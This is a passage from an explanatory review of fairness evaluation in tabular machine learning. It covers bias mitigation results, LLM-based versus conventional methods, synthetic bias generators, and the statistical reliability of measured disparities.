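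### Who gains and who loses

The effects of bias mitigation vary more in size than in direction across datasets. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on tabular data and compared their effects on each group. On average, all eight narrowed the gap between groups by giving the unprivileged group more favourable predictions and the privileged group fewer. In image and language tasks, mitigation often makes results worse for both groups.

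Even this pattern did not appear on every dataset. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions rose significantly in 37.5% to 84.4% of the tasks. The privileged group's average loss could be small. Adversarial debiasing, for example, lowered its average rate from 0.489 to 0.462. A lender can infer little from such an average about what its own applicants would gain or lose.

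### Language models and conventional methods

In April 2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared eight conventional mitigation methods with eight that use a language model as the classifier. The conventional results alone show how much the ranking of methods can change between datasets. The figures below are absolute statistical parity differences for one method of each type, averaged over four kinds of model and three random splits. "Credit" is the Taiwanese credit card data.

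| Table and protected attribute | No mitigation | Correlation tuning (data) | Adversarial debiasing (training) | Equalized odds adjustment (decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 | 0.060 | 0.348 | 0.040 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 | 0.080 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| Credit, sex | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
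| Credit, age | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.027 |

Of the three methods, adversarial debiasing had the smallest gap on Adult and the credit data but the largest on COMPAS, where it widened the gap between the sexes compared with no mitigation. The equalized odds adjustment did best on COMPAS but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Results also depended on the metric. For sex in Adult, adversarial debiasing cut the statistical parity difference by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the equal opportunity difference, from 0.096 to 0.218.

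The language model methods turn each row into text and show the model 16 labelled examples of people before asking for a prediction. They differ mainly in how they choose those examples, for instance by taking equal numbers from each group and label. Compared with the language model methods using GPT-4o-mini, the conventional methods had average statistical parity differences 48.3% lower, average equal opportunity differences 59.6% lower, and accuracy 11.1% higher. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons.

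Much of the conventional methods' advantage in statistical parity comes from one task, COMPAS with race as the protected attribute. Excluding it reduces the advantage from 48% to about 31%. The language model's results on COMPAS also depended heavily on the protected attribute. With balanced examples, its statistical parity difference was 0.015 for sex, better than any conventional method, and 0.551 for race.

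The researchers repeated the test on Adult with four stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and performance. Newer language models have since appeared, so these results may not hold for the best current ones.

Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and label. When the researchers switched from such a set to a random sample of Adult, the average statistical parity difference more than doubled. Balancing the test set removes the gap in base rates between groups, which is one source of this difference.

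Conventional methods also had the advantage of learning from the full training set instead of 16 examples. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training rows improved its results substantially, but the fine-tuned model was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison.

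## Whether patterns found in synthetic data hold in real data

When a mitigation method succeeds on the Adult dataset and fails on COMPAS, researchers can rarely say why, because nobody knows exactly which biases either dataset contains. Some researchers therefore generate synthetic records and add a bias of a chosen kind and strength. They can then change one factor at a time, and they know each record's correct label, which real datasets seldom include.

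Synthetic data can be informative about real data, since TabPFN was trained only on synthetic data and can make predictions on real datasets. But a pattern in fairness gaps found in synthetic data may come from the generator's assumptions rather than from anything that happens to real people. Lenders and Calders (2022) warned in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* that simulated data are unlikely to mirror the complex ways in which people face bias, so results on such data may not generalise.

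### How a generator plants a bias

The Bias on Demand generator by Baumann and colleagues gives each imaginary person a group, an income (or another resource, such as skill), a district of a city, and a score that determines the label. In simplified form, its equations are

income = random amount − h × B

score = a × income − b × district − k × B + random noise

label = 1 if the score is above a cut-off near the average, otherwise 0

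B is 1 for members of the unprivileged group and 0 for everyone else. The researcher sets a and b, which control how much income and district matter, and h and k, which control the strength of the bias. If h and k are zero and the researcher adds none of the other biases, the groups differ only by chance.

| Bias | What the program does to group B |
|---|---|
| Historical, in a column | Lowers actual incomes, which also lowers the scores |
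| Historical, in the label | Lowers the scores directly |
| Measurement, in a column | Leaves actual incomes alone but records lower ones |
| Measurement, in the label | Leaves the true labels alone but records labels based on lowered scores |
| Representation | Drops part of the group and keeps the people with lower incomes |
| Omitted variable | Deletes the income column for everyone before training |

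Historical bias and measurement bias can produce the same entry in a table. Suppose a table lists a woman's income as $25,000, but she would earn $30,000 without any bias. With historical bias, she actually earns $25,000. With measurement bias, she earns $30,000 and the table is wrong, so she is more likely to repay a loan than if she earned $25,000. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the generator to build 25 scenarios in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*. They noted that representation bias can also leave correlations very similar to those from historical bias, so the data alone may not reveal which bias is present.

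Baumann and colleagues showed that the source of bias matters in a college admissions example where a random forest used applicants' test scores. When the scores reflected a real, historical difference in skills, the gaps between groups grew on every metric as the bias increased. Removing the group column had no effect because the scores already contained the same information. When the groups were equally skilled but the test under-recorded one group's skills, a model that had access to the group column corrected for the error. It lost a little accuracy but treated the groups no less fairly. Removing the column prevented that correction and created gaps on every metric.

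In a second example, a bank's records understated how creditworthy women were. Because the data were synthetic, Baumann and colleagues could train the model on the faulty labels and score it against the true ones. Most methods of adjusting the decisions failed because they equalized errors relative to the faulty labels. Either enforcing statistical parity or deleting the group column removed the bias completely.

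Statistical parity succeeded in this experiment because of the equations that generated the data, which lowered every woman's score by the same amount and added no bias to women's incomes. Baumann and colleagues point out that group-specific cut-offs would work less well if the size of the error also depended on other variables. A lender who concluded from this experiment that statistical parity repairs faulty labels would be assuming that the errors in its own labels arose in the same way.

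Newer generators model particular settings in more detail than generators based on an abstract income and score. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan application process with individual agents from two demographic groups and uses the outcomes as training data. *FairSelect* (2026) generates clinical tables from a template inspired by the prediction of glaucoma treatment. Each of its stress tests isolates one problem, such as wrong labels for patients close to the boundary between the two classes, so that researchers can check whether a method corrects that problem. In both papers, the researchers still choose how each bias works.

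### Measuring how hard each group is to classify

The largest test of whether patterns found in synthetic data hold in real tables is the 2025 study by Suárez Ferreira and colleagues. They tested whether an auditor could detect likely unfairness before training a classifier, by checking whether one group's cases are harder to classify than the other's.

*How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), a survey of ways to measure this difficulty, starts from work by Ho and Basu in 2002. They attributed difficulty to three factors: classes that the columns cannot separate, too little data for the number of columns, and a complicated boundary between the classes. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues compute such measures separately for each group and take the absolute difference:

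complexity difference = |complexity of group B − complexity of group A|

The measure called C2 describes how unevenly the two labels are distributed. For a group with base rate p,

C2 = 1 − 2 / [p / (1 − p) + (1 − p) / p]

C2 is 0 when half the group has the favourable label and approaches 1 as one label becomes rare. For the lender in the opening section, C2 is 0 in group A, where half repaid, and 1 − 2 / (0.25 + 4) = 0.53 in group B, where a fifth repaid. The complexity difference is therefore 0.53.

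N1 measures the share of people near the boundary between the labels. The program links everyone into one network, keeping the total distance between linked records as short as possible, and counts the people directly linked to someone with the other label. Suppose six borrowers form a chain in order of income, with labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The second, third, fifth and sixth have a neighbour with a different label, so N1 is 4/6, or 0.67. If the labels were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, only the middle two would count, and N1 would be 0.33.

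N1 should matter most for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict a person's label from similar people. C2 is more obviously connected to statistical parity, because C2 depends only on the base rate.

### Rules from 73 synthetic datasets

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues generated 73 synthetic datasets with different biases. They trained logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each dataset, and checked whether the fairness metrics were within the ±0.1 band. They then looked for association rules of the form "if the groups differ markedly in complexity, then a given classifier gives an unfair result on a given metric".

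Three numbers describe a rule:

support = datasets with both X and Y / all datasets

confidence = datasets with both X and Y / datasets with X

lift = confidence / share of all datasets with Y

Suppose 40 of 100 datasets have a complexity difference, 50 have an unfair result, and 30 have both. The support is 30/100 = 0.30, the confidence is 30/40 = 0.75, and the lift is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. Unfair results are therefore 1.5 times as common among datasets with the difference as among all datasets. A lift of 1 would mean the complexity difference does not help predict unfairness, however high the confidence.

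The search produced 24 rules. With decision trees, 97% of the synthetic datasets with a difference in C2 had an unfair statistical parity result. With nearest neighbours, the association between a difference in N1 and unequal opportunity had a lift of 3.49.

However, some of the planted biases affected neither the complexity measures nor the fairness metrics. The generator's design helps explain this. Baumann and colleagues explain that removing members of a group at random does not create a disparity on its own, although it can worsen an existing one. Deleting a relevant column is also usually harmless if the remaining columns don't depend on the group. In their admissions example, a model could even correct for measurement bias by using the group column. An auditor who finds no difference between groups in complexity or fairness metrics therefore can't conclude that the data are unbiased.

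### The same rules on 30 real cases

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues then checked the 24 rules on their 30 real cases. They had fixed the rules before looking at real data, which made this a fairer test than searching the real cases for patterns, because a search of only 30 cases would find some by chance.

Both of the rules described above became much weaker:

| Rule | Measure | 73 synthetic datasets | 30 real cases |
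|---|---|---|---|
| C2 difference, then unfair statistical parity under decision trees | Confidence | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| N1 difference, then unequal opportunity under nearest neighbours | Lift | 3.49 | 1.39 |

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the rules often held in the real cases. Whether they are right depends partly on how common unfair results were overall. On statistical parity, 67% of the real cases fell outside the ±0.1 band under logistic regression, compared with 47% under both decision trees and nearest neighbours. A rule that predicted unfairness from an irrelevant condition would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time for logistic regression. A confidence of 0.67 would tell us nothing useful for that model, but would be a real improvement on the 47% for decision trees.

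A better test compares the cases that meet a rule's condition with those that don't. The counts below for each category are reconstructed from the paper's percentages; the paper doesn't report them. C2 depends only on the data, so the same 18 cases meet the condition for both classifiers.

| Unfair statistical parity under | 18 cases with a C2 difference | 12 cases without | All 30 cases | Confidence | Lift |
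|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Decision tree | 12 | 2 | 14 | 0.67 | 1.43 |

With logistic regression, 89% of the cases with a C2 difference were unfair, compared with 33% of the others. With trees, the figures were 67% and 17%. If C2 were unrelated to statistical parity, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about three times in 1,000 for logistic regression and nine times in 1,000 for trees. These odds somewhat overstate the certainty because the calculation assumes that the 30 cases are independent, and some share the same rows. Even so, the C2 rules hold up well. The rule for trees has lower confidence but slightly higher lift, because unfair results were rarer with trees overall.

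The evidence for the N1 rule is weaker. Its lift of 1.39 means unequal opportunity was 39% more common among cases with an N1 difference than among all cases. The fall from 3.49 overstates how much the rule weakened if unequal opportunity was more common in the real data, because the maximum lift is lower for more common outcomes. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a lift of 3.49 is possible only if the outcome occurs in at most 29% of datasets. A rule that is right 90% of the time has a lift of 3.6 if the outcome occurs in a quarter of datasets, but only 1.8 if it occurs in half.

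The highest lift on the real data, 2.14, is based on only three cases. A rule would get that lift if it were right in all three about an outcome found in 14 of the 30 cases. Three cases chosen at random would all have that outcome about 9% of the time, so one such result among 24 rules is unsurprising. If one of the three cases had turned out fair, the lift would have been about 1.5.

"Frequently confirmed" therefore reasonably describes the rules linking C2 to statistical parity, but it is too strong for rules with a low lift or only a few supporting cases. These differences also tend to go with unfair results in the real data, but much less reliably than in the synthetic data.

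### What C2 adds to the base rates

The best-supported pattern is also the least surprising, because C2 is calculated from the base rate and a classifier's statistical parity difference tends to follow the difference in base rates. An auditor who can compute C2 for each group already has both base rates and could subtract one from the other.

Subtracting one group's base rate from the other's would usually be better, because C2 does not depend on which label is rarer. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B have the favourable label, C2 is the same in both groups and the complexity difference is zero, but a perfect classifier would still have a statistical parity difference of −0.40. The table below applies the formula to several pairs of base rates, including those Ceccon and colleagues reported for the two real datasets.

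| Groups | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | Difference in base rates | C2, A | C2, B | C2 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Opposite majorities | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| German Credit, age | 0.73 | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

German Credit has a larger C2 difference than Communities and Crime, although its gap in base rates is less than a third as large. Four cases were unfair under logistic regression but had no C2 difference. Some of these may be tables where the two groups have opposite majorities.

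C2 can also give a false alarm when the classifier learns little. With the German Credit base rates, equal error rates in both groups and a TPR − FPR of 0.4, the statistical parity difference would be −0.15 × 0.4 = −0.06, which is within the band despite the clear difference in C2. A classifier may learn a synthetic label more easily than a real outcome, because the synthetic label follows a simple equation plus noise. Synthetic data would then produce fewer such false alarms.

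N1 contains information that the base rates don't, so it could be more useful in principle. But it counts people near the boundary whichever label they have, while equal opportunity compares only people with the favourable label. A group with many borderline cases may get more false positives instead of more false negatives, and equal opportunity doesn't measure false positives.

Real tables differ from each other in many more ways than synthetic ones do, including size, columns and what the label means. In the smaller tables, chance alone can move a result across the ±0.1 limit.

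### Generated records based on real bank customers

Another approach is to learn the table's structure from real records and add only the bias artificially. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) released Bank Account Fraud, a suite of six datasets based on applications to open an account at a large bank. Each dataset has a million rows and 30 columns and covers eight months. The task is to predict which applications are fraudulent.

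Jesus and colleagues first chose the 30 columns, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and added random noise to protect the applicants' privacy. They then trained 70 generative adversarial networks with different settings. In each, one network learns to generate artificial rows that a second network, trained to detect them, can't distinguish from the training rows. The researchers compared the distributions and correlations of the generated columns with those in the original data. They also trained fraud models on generated rows and tested them on real ones, and vice versa.

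Some variants have different numbers of people sampled by age group and label, and others have two artificial columns added that make fraud easier to detect in one group. The first six months of data are for training and the last two for testing.

| Dataset | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |
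| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to detect in the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3% in training, 1.5% in testing | 1.7% in training, 1.5% in testing | None |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As in variant III, but only in training |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 boosted-tree models on each dataset, with no bias mitigation. They set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applicants, then divided the lower of the two age groups' rates of wrongful flags by the higher. The best-performing models on the base dataset had a ratio of about 0.3, so legitimate applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely to face rejection as younger ones. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the models would have flagged about 11% of the older legitimate applicants and 3% of the younger ones.

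Many models were fairer on variant I, where the groups had equal fraud rates, even though the older group's share of the data was less than half what it was originally. This agrees with evidence from Ceccon and colleagues that a group's size often matters less than its labels.

The researchers were surprised that the models were about as fair on variant II as on the base dataset, even though the older group's fraud rate was almost five times the younger group's, compared with twice in the base dataset. This may be partly because the variant also made the groups equal in size. Measuring fairness as a ratio matters too. With equal groups, a ratio of 0.3 corresponds to wrongful flags for about 8% of older and 2% of younger applicants. The ratio is the same in the base dataset, but the difference between the two percentages is about two points larger there.

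When the pattern of bias changed between training and testing, as in variants IV and V, the models detected less fraud than on comparable datasets without that change. The models that did best on the base dataset were often not the best on these variants. A model chosen using one version of the data could therefore be a poor choice for another, even though all six versions come from the same generator.

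Bank Account Fraud is more realistic than a table built from a few equations, but only the bias added to its variants has a known size. The variants also keep whatever biases the original bank data contained, apart from the disparities that the sampling changed. All six datasets come from a single bank and a single task, so they count as one source of evidence about how widely a pattern holds.

### Real people with two sets of labels

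Real data can also have a known bias if each person has both a biased label and a more reliable one. Lenders and Calders produced such a dataset from student records that included exam results. They asked participants to predict the results from limited information about each student, expecting stereotypes about lazy or immature boys to influence the answers. A preliminary study found the expected bias against boys. The predictions served as the biased labels and the actual results as the fair ones.

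Researchers who have both the biased and the actual labels can test the common claim that fairness reduces accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 girls and 80 of 100 boys pass an exam, but the biased labels record only 60 of the boys as passing. A classifier that reproduces the biased labels has a statistical parity difference of −0.20. It scores 100% on those labels but 90% on the actual results, because it wrongly fails 20 boys. A classifier that predicts every actual result correctly has no gap, but it scores only 90% on the biased labels. A researcher who had only the biased labels would conclude that closing the gap had reduced accuracy by ten percentage points.

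Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found this pattern in the student table. They trained neural networks on the biased labels with different mitigation methods and averaged the results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods that had looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the actual results.

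This is direct evidence that a standard benchmark can rank methods wrongly, but it comes from one table with 856 rows. The participants were guessing in an experiment, so their errors may differ from those of teachers or employers making real decisions. Defrance and colleagues describe the actual results as less biased, not free of bias. The gain in accuracy also depends on boys and girls having similar actual results. If the true base rates differed widely, forcing equal pass rates would create new errors.

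Tables with two labels are rare, so Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, add a controlled bias to real ones. They used four tables of students: two versions of the Portuguese student data and two courses from an online university. The groups had very similar pass rates in all four, and the researchers assumed that the original records represented a fair world. They then reduced the scores of boys or men:

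biased score = true score − strength × half the range of scores + random noise

If marks run from 0 to 20 and the strength is 0.2, each boy loses two marks before noise is added, so a boy with 11 drops to 9 and fails if the pass mark is 10. In other experiments, the researchers left the scores unchanged and removed people instead. They removed members of the disadvantaged group at random, removed its low scorers more often, or removed its successful members along with unsuccessful members of the other group.

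Legast and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the biased data, with and without eight mitigation procedures. They tested each model on both the biased and original versions of the test data. Wrong labels distorted accuracy and the equalized odds difference but not the statistical parity difference, which is calculated without the true label. Removing people distorted all three, though generally by less. For example, when low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group were missing from the test data, the models looked fairer on statistical parity than they were. How well the mitigation methods worked also depended on which bias the researchers had added.

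These experiments support the finding from *ABCFair* with more data. Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they measured results on the original data. That result depends on their choice of tables in which the groups were nearly equal to begin with. An auditor using COMPAS or German Credit has no such baseline and could not use the same test to tell whether a gap in the labels reflects a recording error or a real difference.

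The distortion also affects how to interpret the test on 30 real cases. Wrong labels in a table can make a check of the N1 rule against equal opportunity succeed or fail. They have less effect on a check of the C2 rule against statistical parity, because only C2 uses the labels directly. The classifier still learns from the wrong labels, though, so they can affect statistical parity indirectly.

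## How far the measured disparities can be trusted

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues tested 30 real cases and counted a case as unfair if its gap was outside ±0.1. One case has only 70 rows, and chance alone can easily produce a gap that large in such a small table.

### The margin of error

The people in a table are a sample of those a classifier might be used on, so the measured gap differs somewhat from the true one. If r is a group's rate of favourable predictions and n its number of people, the 95% confidence interval for the statistical parity difference is roughly

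difference ± 1.96 × √{r(A) × [1 − r(A)] / n(A) + r(B) × [1 − r(B)] / n(B)}

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true difference. If 70 people divide evenly into two groups and both rates are near one half, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.25/35 + 0.25/35) = 0.23

The interval is therefore more than twice as wide as the fair band. A measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from −0.23 to +0.23. This range assumes the auditor can test the classifier on all 70 people; if the test set has only 21 of them, the margin is about 0.43. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 190 people per group, and reducing it to 0.05 takes four times as many.

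Metrics calculated from only some of the people have wider margins of error. The lender's statistical parity difference of −0.30 has a margin of 0.13, so it is clearly outside the band. But its equal opportunity difference of −0.10 is based on only 50 borrowers in group A and 20 in group B. Its margin is 0.23, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.13.

The formula is inaccurate for very small groups. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws rows at random from the table, with replacement, and measures how much the gap varies. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), bootstrap intervals are also unreliable when samples are extremely small. For example, if a lender approved all five members of a group, the group's approval rate would be 100% in every redrawn sample, which would wrongly suggest that the rate is certain.

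Disparity estimates are also less reliable when auditors get only part of an organisation's data. *Access Denied* (2025) found that cutting an audit's sample by 70% lowered the average share of estimates inside the full audit's confidence interval from 100% to 68%.

### Why small groups look more unequal

Many studies report absolute gaps, which chance tends to inflate. Errors in a signed difference cancel out over many samples, but an absolute difference can't fall below zero, so chance can only increase it when the true gap is zero. With 35 people in each group and a true rate of one half in both, the absolute difference averages about 0.10, and a classifier that treated the groups equally would fail the ±0.1 test about 40% of the time.

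Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences among many groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. For the variance, which measures how widely the groups' rates are spread, they derived the exact excess:

expected variance of measured rates = true variance + average squared standard error

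A group's standard error is the typical size of the chance error in its rate. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the measured variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, and the highest and lowest measured accuracies will usually be more than 25 percentage points apart.

Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimate of variance between groups. Bootstrap intervals need a further correction, because resampling the rows adds more chance error. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a classifier was equally accurate for 100 groups, so the true variance was zero. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never included zero, while the interval with both corrections included it more than 99% of the time.

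They then tested boosted trees on Adult, using five racial groups and eight age bands, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test set. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by both race and age. The corrected intervals included zero for both, though some groups are too small to show whether the rates are equal. Chance is therefore another reason why audits with more groups tend to report larger gaps.

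### Many tests, some false alarms

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm, on average, in one of 20 cases where there is no true gap. If a classifier had no true gap in any of FairGround's 136 scenarios, an auditor would still expect 136 × 0.05 = 6.8 false alarms. Because many scenarios share rows, the false alarms would tend to cluster, with one unusual sample causing several at once. Testing several metrics and algorithms adds more false alarms.

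The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 136 tests, a result would count only if its probability of arising by chance were below 0.04%. Few gaps in small tables could meet that threshold, so the auditor would miss real disparities.

Multiple testing is harder to notice when an auditor compares several groups but tests only the pair with the largest gap. Five racial groups form ten pairs, and the largest of ten gaps is likely to look significant. Zhang and Chu included such a test in their audits and warn that it overstates the evidence.

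Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, simulated audits to see when an organisation should act. A rule based only on the size of the gap gave false alarms in 37% of the cases that did not call for action and missed 16% of those that did. A rule based only on statistical precision reduced false alarms to 23% but missed 45% of the cases that needed action. Their rule combines the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people with the favourable label in the smaller group. It gave false alarms in 3.7% of the cases that did not call for action and missed 4.8% of those that did.

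In 38 audits of benchmark data, the gap-only rule recommended mitigation in 32. Fan and Wang's rule recommended it in eight and recommended collecting more data first in another 20. Nobody knows which of these audits called for mitigation, so the comparison shows that the evidence is often thin, but not that Fan and Wang's rule made the right decisions. In simulations where serious bias was very rare, a version of their rule tuned in a different setting was too cautious, and its loss from errors was 54.5% higher than that of the best rule for that setting.

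### Choices that papers leave out

Two researchers can also get different gaps from the same table because they prepare it differently. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of tabular datasets in 142 papers published up to 2021. Of the 262 uses that involved prediction, 16% gave too little information to identify the label, and 9% too little to identify the protected attribute. In half, a reader would have to guess which columns the model used or could not tell at all. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 uses. Among the 59 COMPAS papers whose handling of race could be determined, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six.

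Simson and colleagues also looked at nine papers that used the Bank Marketing dataset and found seven combinations of file version, protected attribute and grouping. They trained 13 models on each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by equalized odds difference. Between combinations, the performance rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.747, but the fairness rankings averaged only 0.04. The fairest model on one combination could be among the least fair on another.

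This comparison probably overstates the effect of data preparation alone, because the protected attribute was age in some combinations and job or marital status in others. There is little reason to expect the model that is fairest by age to also be fairest by marital status. Readers who see only the name "Bank" can't tell which protected attribute a paper used. Simson and colleagues later built FairGround partly to make such choices explicit.

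*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) systematically varied nine design decisions on the Folktables public coverage task, such as which columns to include and whether to group ages into bands. Across the 61,440 resulting combinations, the equalized odds difference between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1 and had little relation to predictive performance.

The researchers then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied only whether to merge racial groups, whether to exclude small ones, and which part of the test data to use. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. A developer could therefore make a model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, which the researchers call fairness hacking.

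Tiny groups probably account for much of this spread. The smallest racial group was 0.01% of the data, so its error rates may depend on only a few people. Because the metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, those few people can determine the result. Merging all the smaller groups removes that instability. Small groups may also explain why how people were divided between training and test sets was the most influential of the nine decisions, since this determines which few members of a tiny group the model is tested on.

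### Training the same model again

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much predictions depend on the particular rows used for training. They typically drew 101 random samples from a table's training data, trained a model on each, and compared the predictions for the same person. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models agree:

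self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (models predicting 1) × (models predicting 0) / [all models × (all models − 1)]

If 71 of 101 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 30 predict the opposite, the self-consistency is 1 − 2 × 71 × 30 / (101 × 100) = 0.58. A value near 0.5 means the prediction is close to a coin toss. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5.

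Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote, and made no prediction for people whose self-consistency was below 0.75. On almost every table, the remaining gaps in error rates were small. They concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair once chance variation between models is averaged out, and that earlier papers often reported unfairness because they tested only a few models. Adult was one of two exceptions. Its gap between men's and women's false negative rates was 6.3 percentage points for the individual models, and 4.1 or 5.8 after voting, depending on the version of the method.

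The evidence on arbitrary predictions is strong, but the conclusion about fairness goes too far. Making no prediction for uncertain cases removes many of the likely errors from the audit. The simpler version of the method would exclude almost half of the defendants in COMPAS, whose cases someone would still have to decide. Averaging doesn't always remove the gap, either. The average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS was only about 2 percentage points, but Ceccon and colleagues, who also averaged over several runs, found an equal opportunity difference of 0.17 by race on the same dataset. Differences in how the two studies prepared the data may explain the disagreement. Voting also does nothing about statistical parity gaps that come from different base rates.

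### Running the same model on another machine

The way a computer rounds numbers can change a model's decisions, even without retraining. In November 2026, Zhang and Chu kept the model, records and cut-off fixed and varied only how the model ran. For a small language model, switching to faster but less precise arithmetic changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and some of the people affected differed between the two. No pass-or-fail result changed in the tests they had planned.

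Storing a model's numbers in a shorter format, as companies often do to save memory and time, has larger effects. Zhang and Chu checked 60 results for the language model and two kinds of tabular model against a tolerance of 0.05. Shorter formats changed six of the 17 results whose confidence interval included 0.05, and none of the other 43. They noticed this pattern only afterwards and found an exception at another cut-off. Still, it suggests that auditors can use confidence intervals to identify fragile results.

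In a larger language model, a shorter format reduced the statistical parity difference between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, so the model passed a test it had previously failed. But the shorter format also raised the share of people who received the favourable prediction from 45% to 54%. When the researchers selected the same number of people in both versions, the gap was 0.054 and the model failed again.

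### Faults that more rows do not fix

Adding records narrows a confidence interval but does not correct faulty records. *The Fragility of Fairness* examines three faults that can distort an audit even without a coding error.

Using a proxy label is a form of measurement bias. For example, an employer who wants to predict how good an employee will be may have only performance reviews, which can be biased.

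With selection bias, the records cover only part of the relevant population. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

The third fault arises when the decision-maker's other policies affect the outcome. If a bank charges one group higher interest, that group will find it harder to repay, and an audit of the bank's approval decisions would not account for the bank's role in the resulting defaults.

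The researchers looked for these faults in the datasets from Le Quy and colleagues' survey, leaving out tables such as Adult that do not correspond to a real decision. Of the remaining 14 datasets, they report that 69% had proxy labels, 85% had selection bias, 85% had outcomes shaped by other policies, and about 61% had all three. However, the paper's appendix has ratings for only 12 datasets, and the corresponding counts there are nine (75%), 11 (92%), 11 (92%) and eight (67%). The faults are common by either count. But the ratings are judgements about how someone might use each table, and the researchers counted two versions of COMPAS and two of the Portuguese school data as separate datasets.

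### Calculating the bounds

Sensitivity analysis estimates how far a metric could be from its true value if the records had a given amount of error. Suppose the lender lost some payment records, so that up to 10 of its 200 borrowers (5%) are recorded as defaulting when they actually repaid, and all other labels are correct. The auditor doesn't know which borrowers are mislabeled, so they calculate bounds on the metric from the most extreme possibilities.

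| Metric | From the records | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Predictive parity difference (false discovery rate) | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |

The equal opportunity difference is lowest if all ten are rejected borrowers in group B. In that case, the classifier approved 14 of the 30 people in that group who repaid, and the difference is 14/30 − 40/50 = −0.33. It is highest if two are approved borrowers in group B and eight are rejected borrowers in group A, which gives 16/22 − 40/58 = +0.04.

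The predictive parity difference is lowest, at 0/20 − 10/50 = −0.20, if all six of group B's false positives actually repaid. It is highest, at 6/20 − 0/50 = +0.30, if all ten of group A's false positives did.

For larger problems, *The Fragility of Fairness* uses software to compute bounds on the metric. The auditor draws a diagram of what may influence what, including the true label, the recorded label and unobserved factors, and sets a limit on the error. Because the group, label and prediction each have only a few possible values, the unobserved factors can be reduced to a finite number of types of people. Each possible explanation of the data then specifies the share of people of each type. The software searches for the shares that make the metric as high or as low as possible while fitting the records and respecting the limit. It repeatedly divides the possibilities into regions and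 discards those that can't contain the extreme value. If it stops early, the bounds are still valid, but wider than necessary.

Earlier researchers had used algebra to derive bounds for COMPAS, assuming that every recorded reoffence was real but some offences went unrecorded. The software reproduced these bounds, but they changed considerably under the opposite assumption, that some recorded reoffences were false.

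### Why some metrics hold up better

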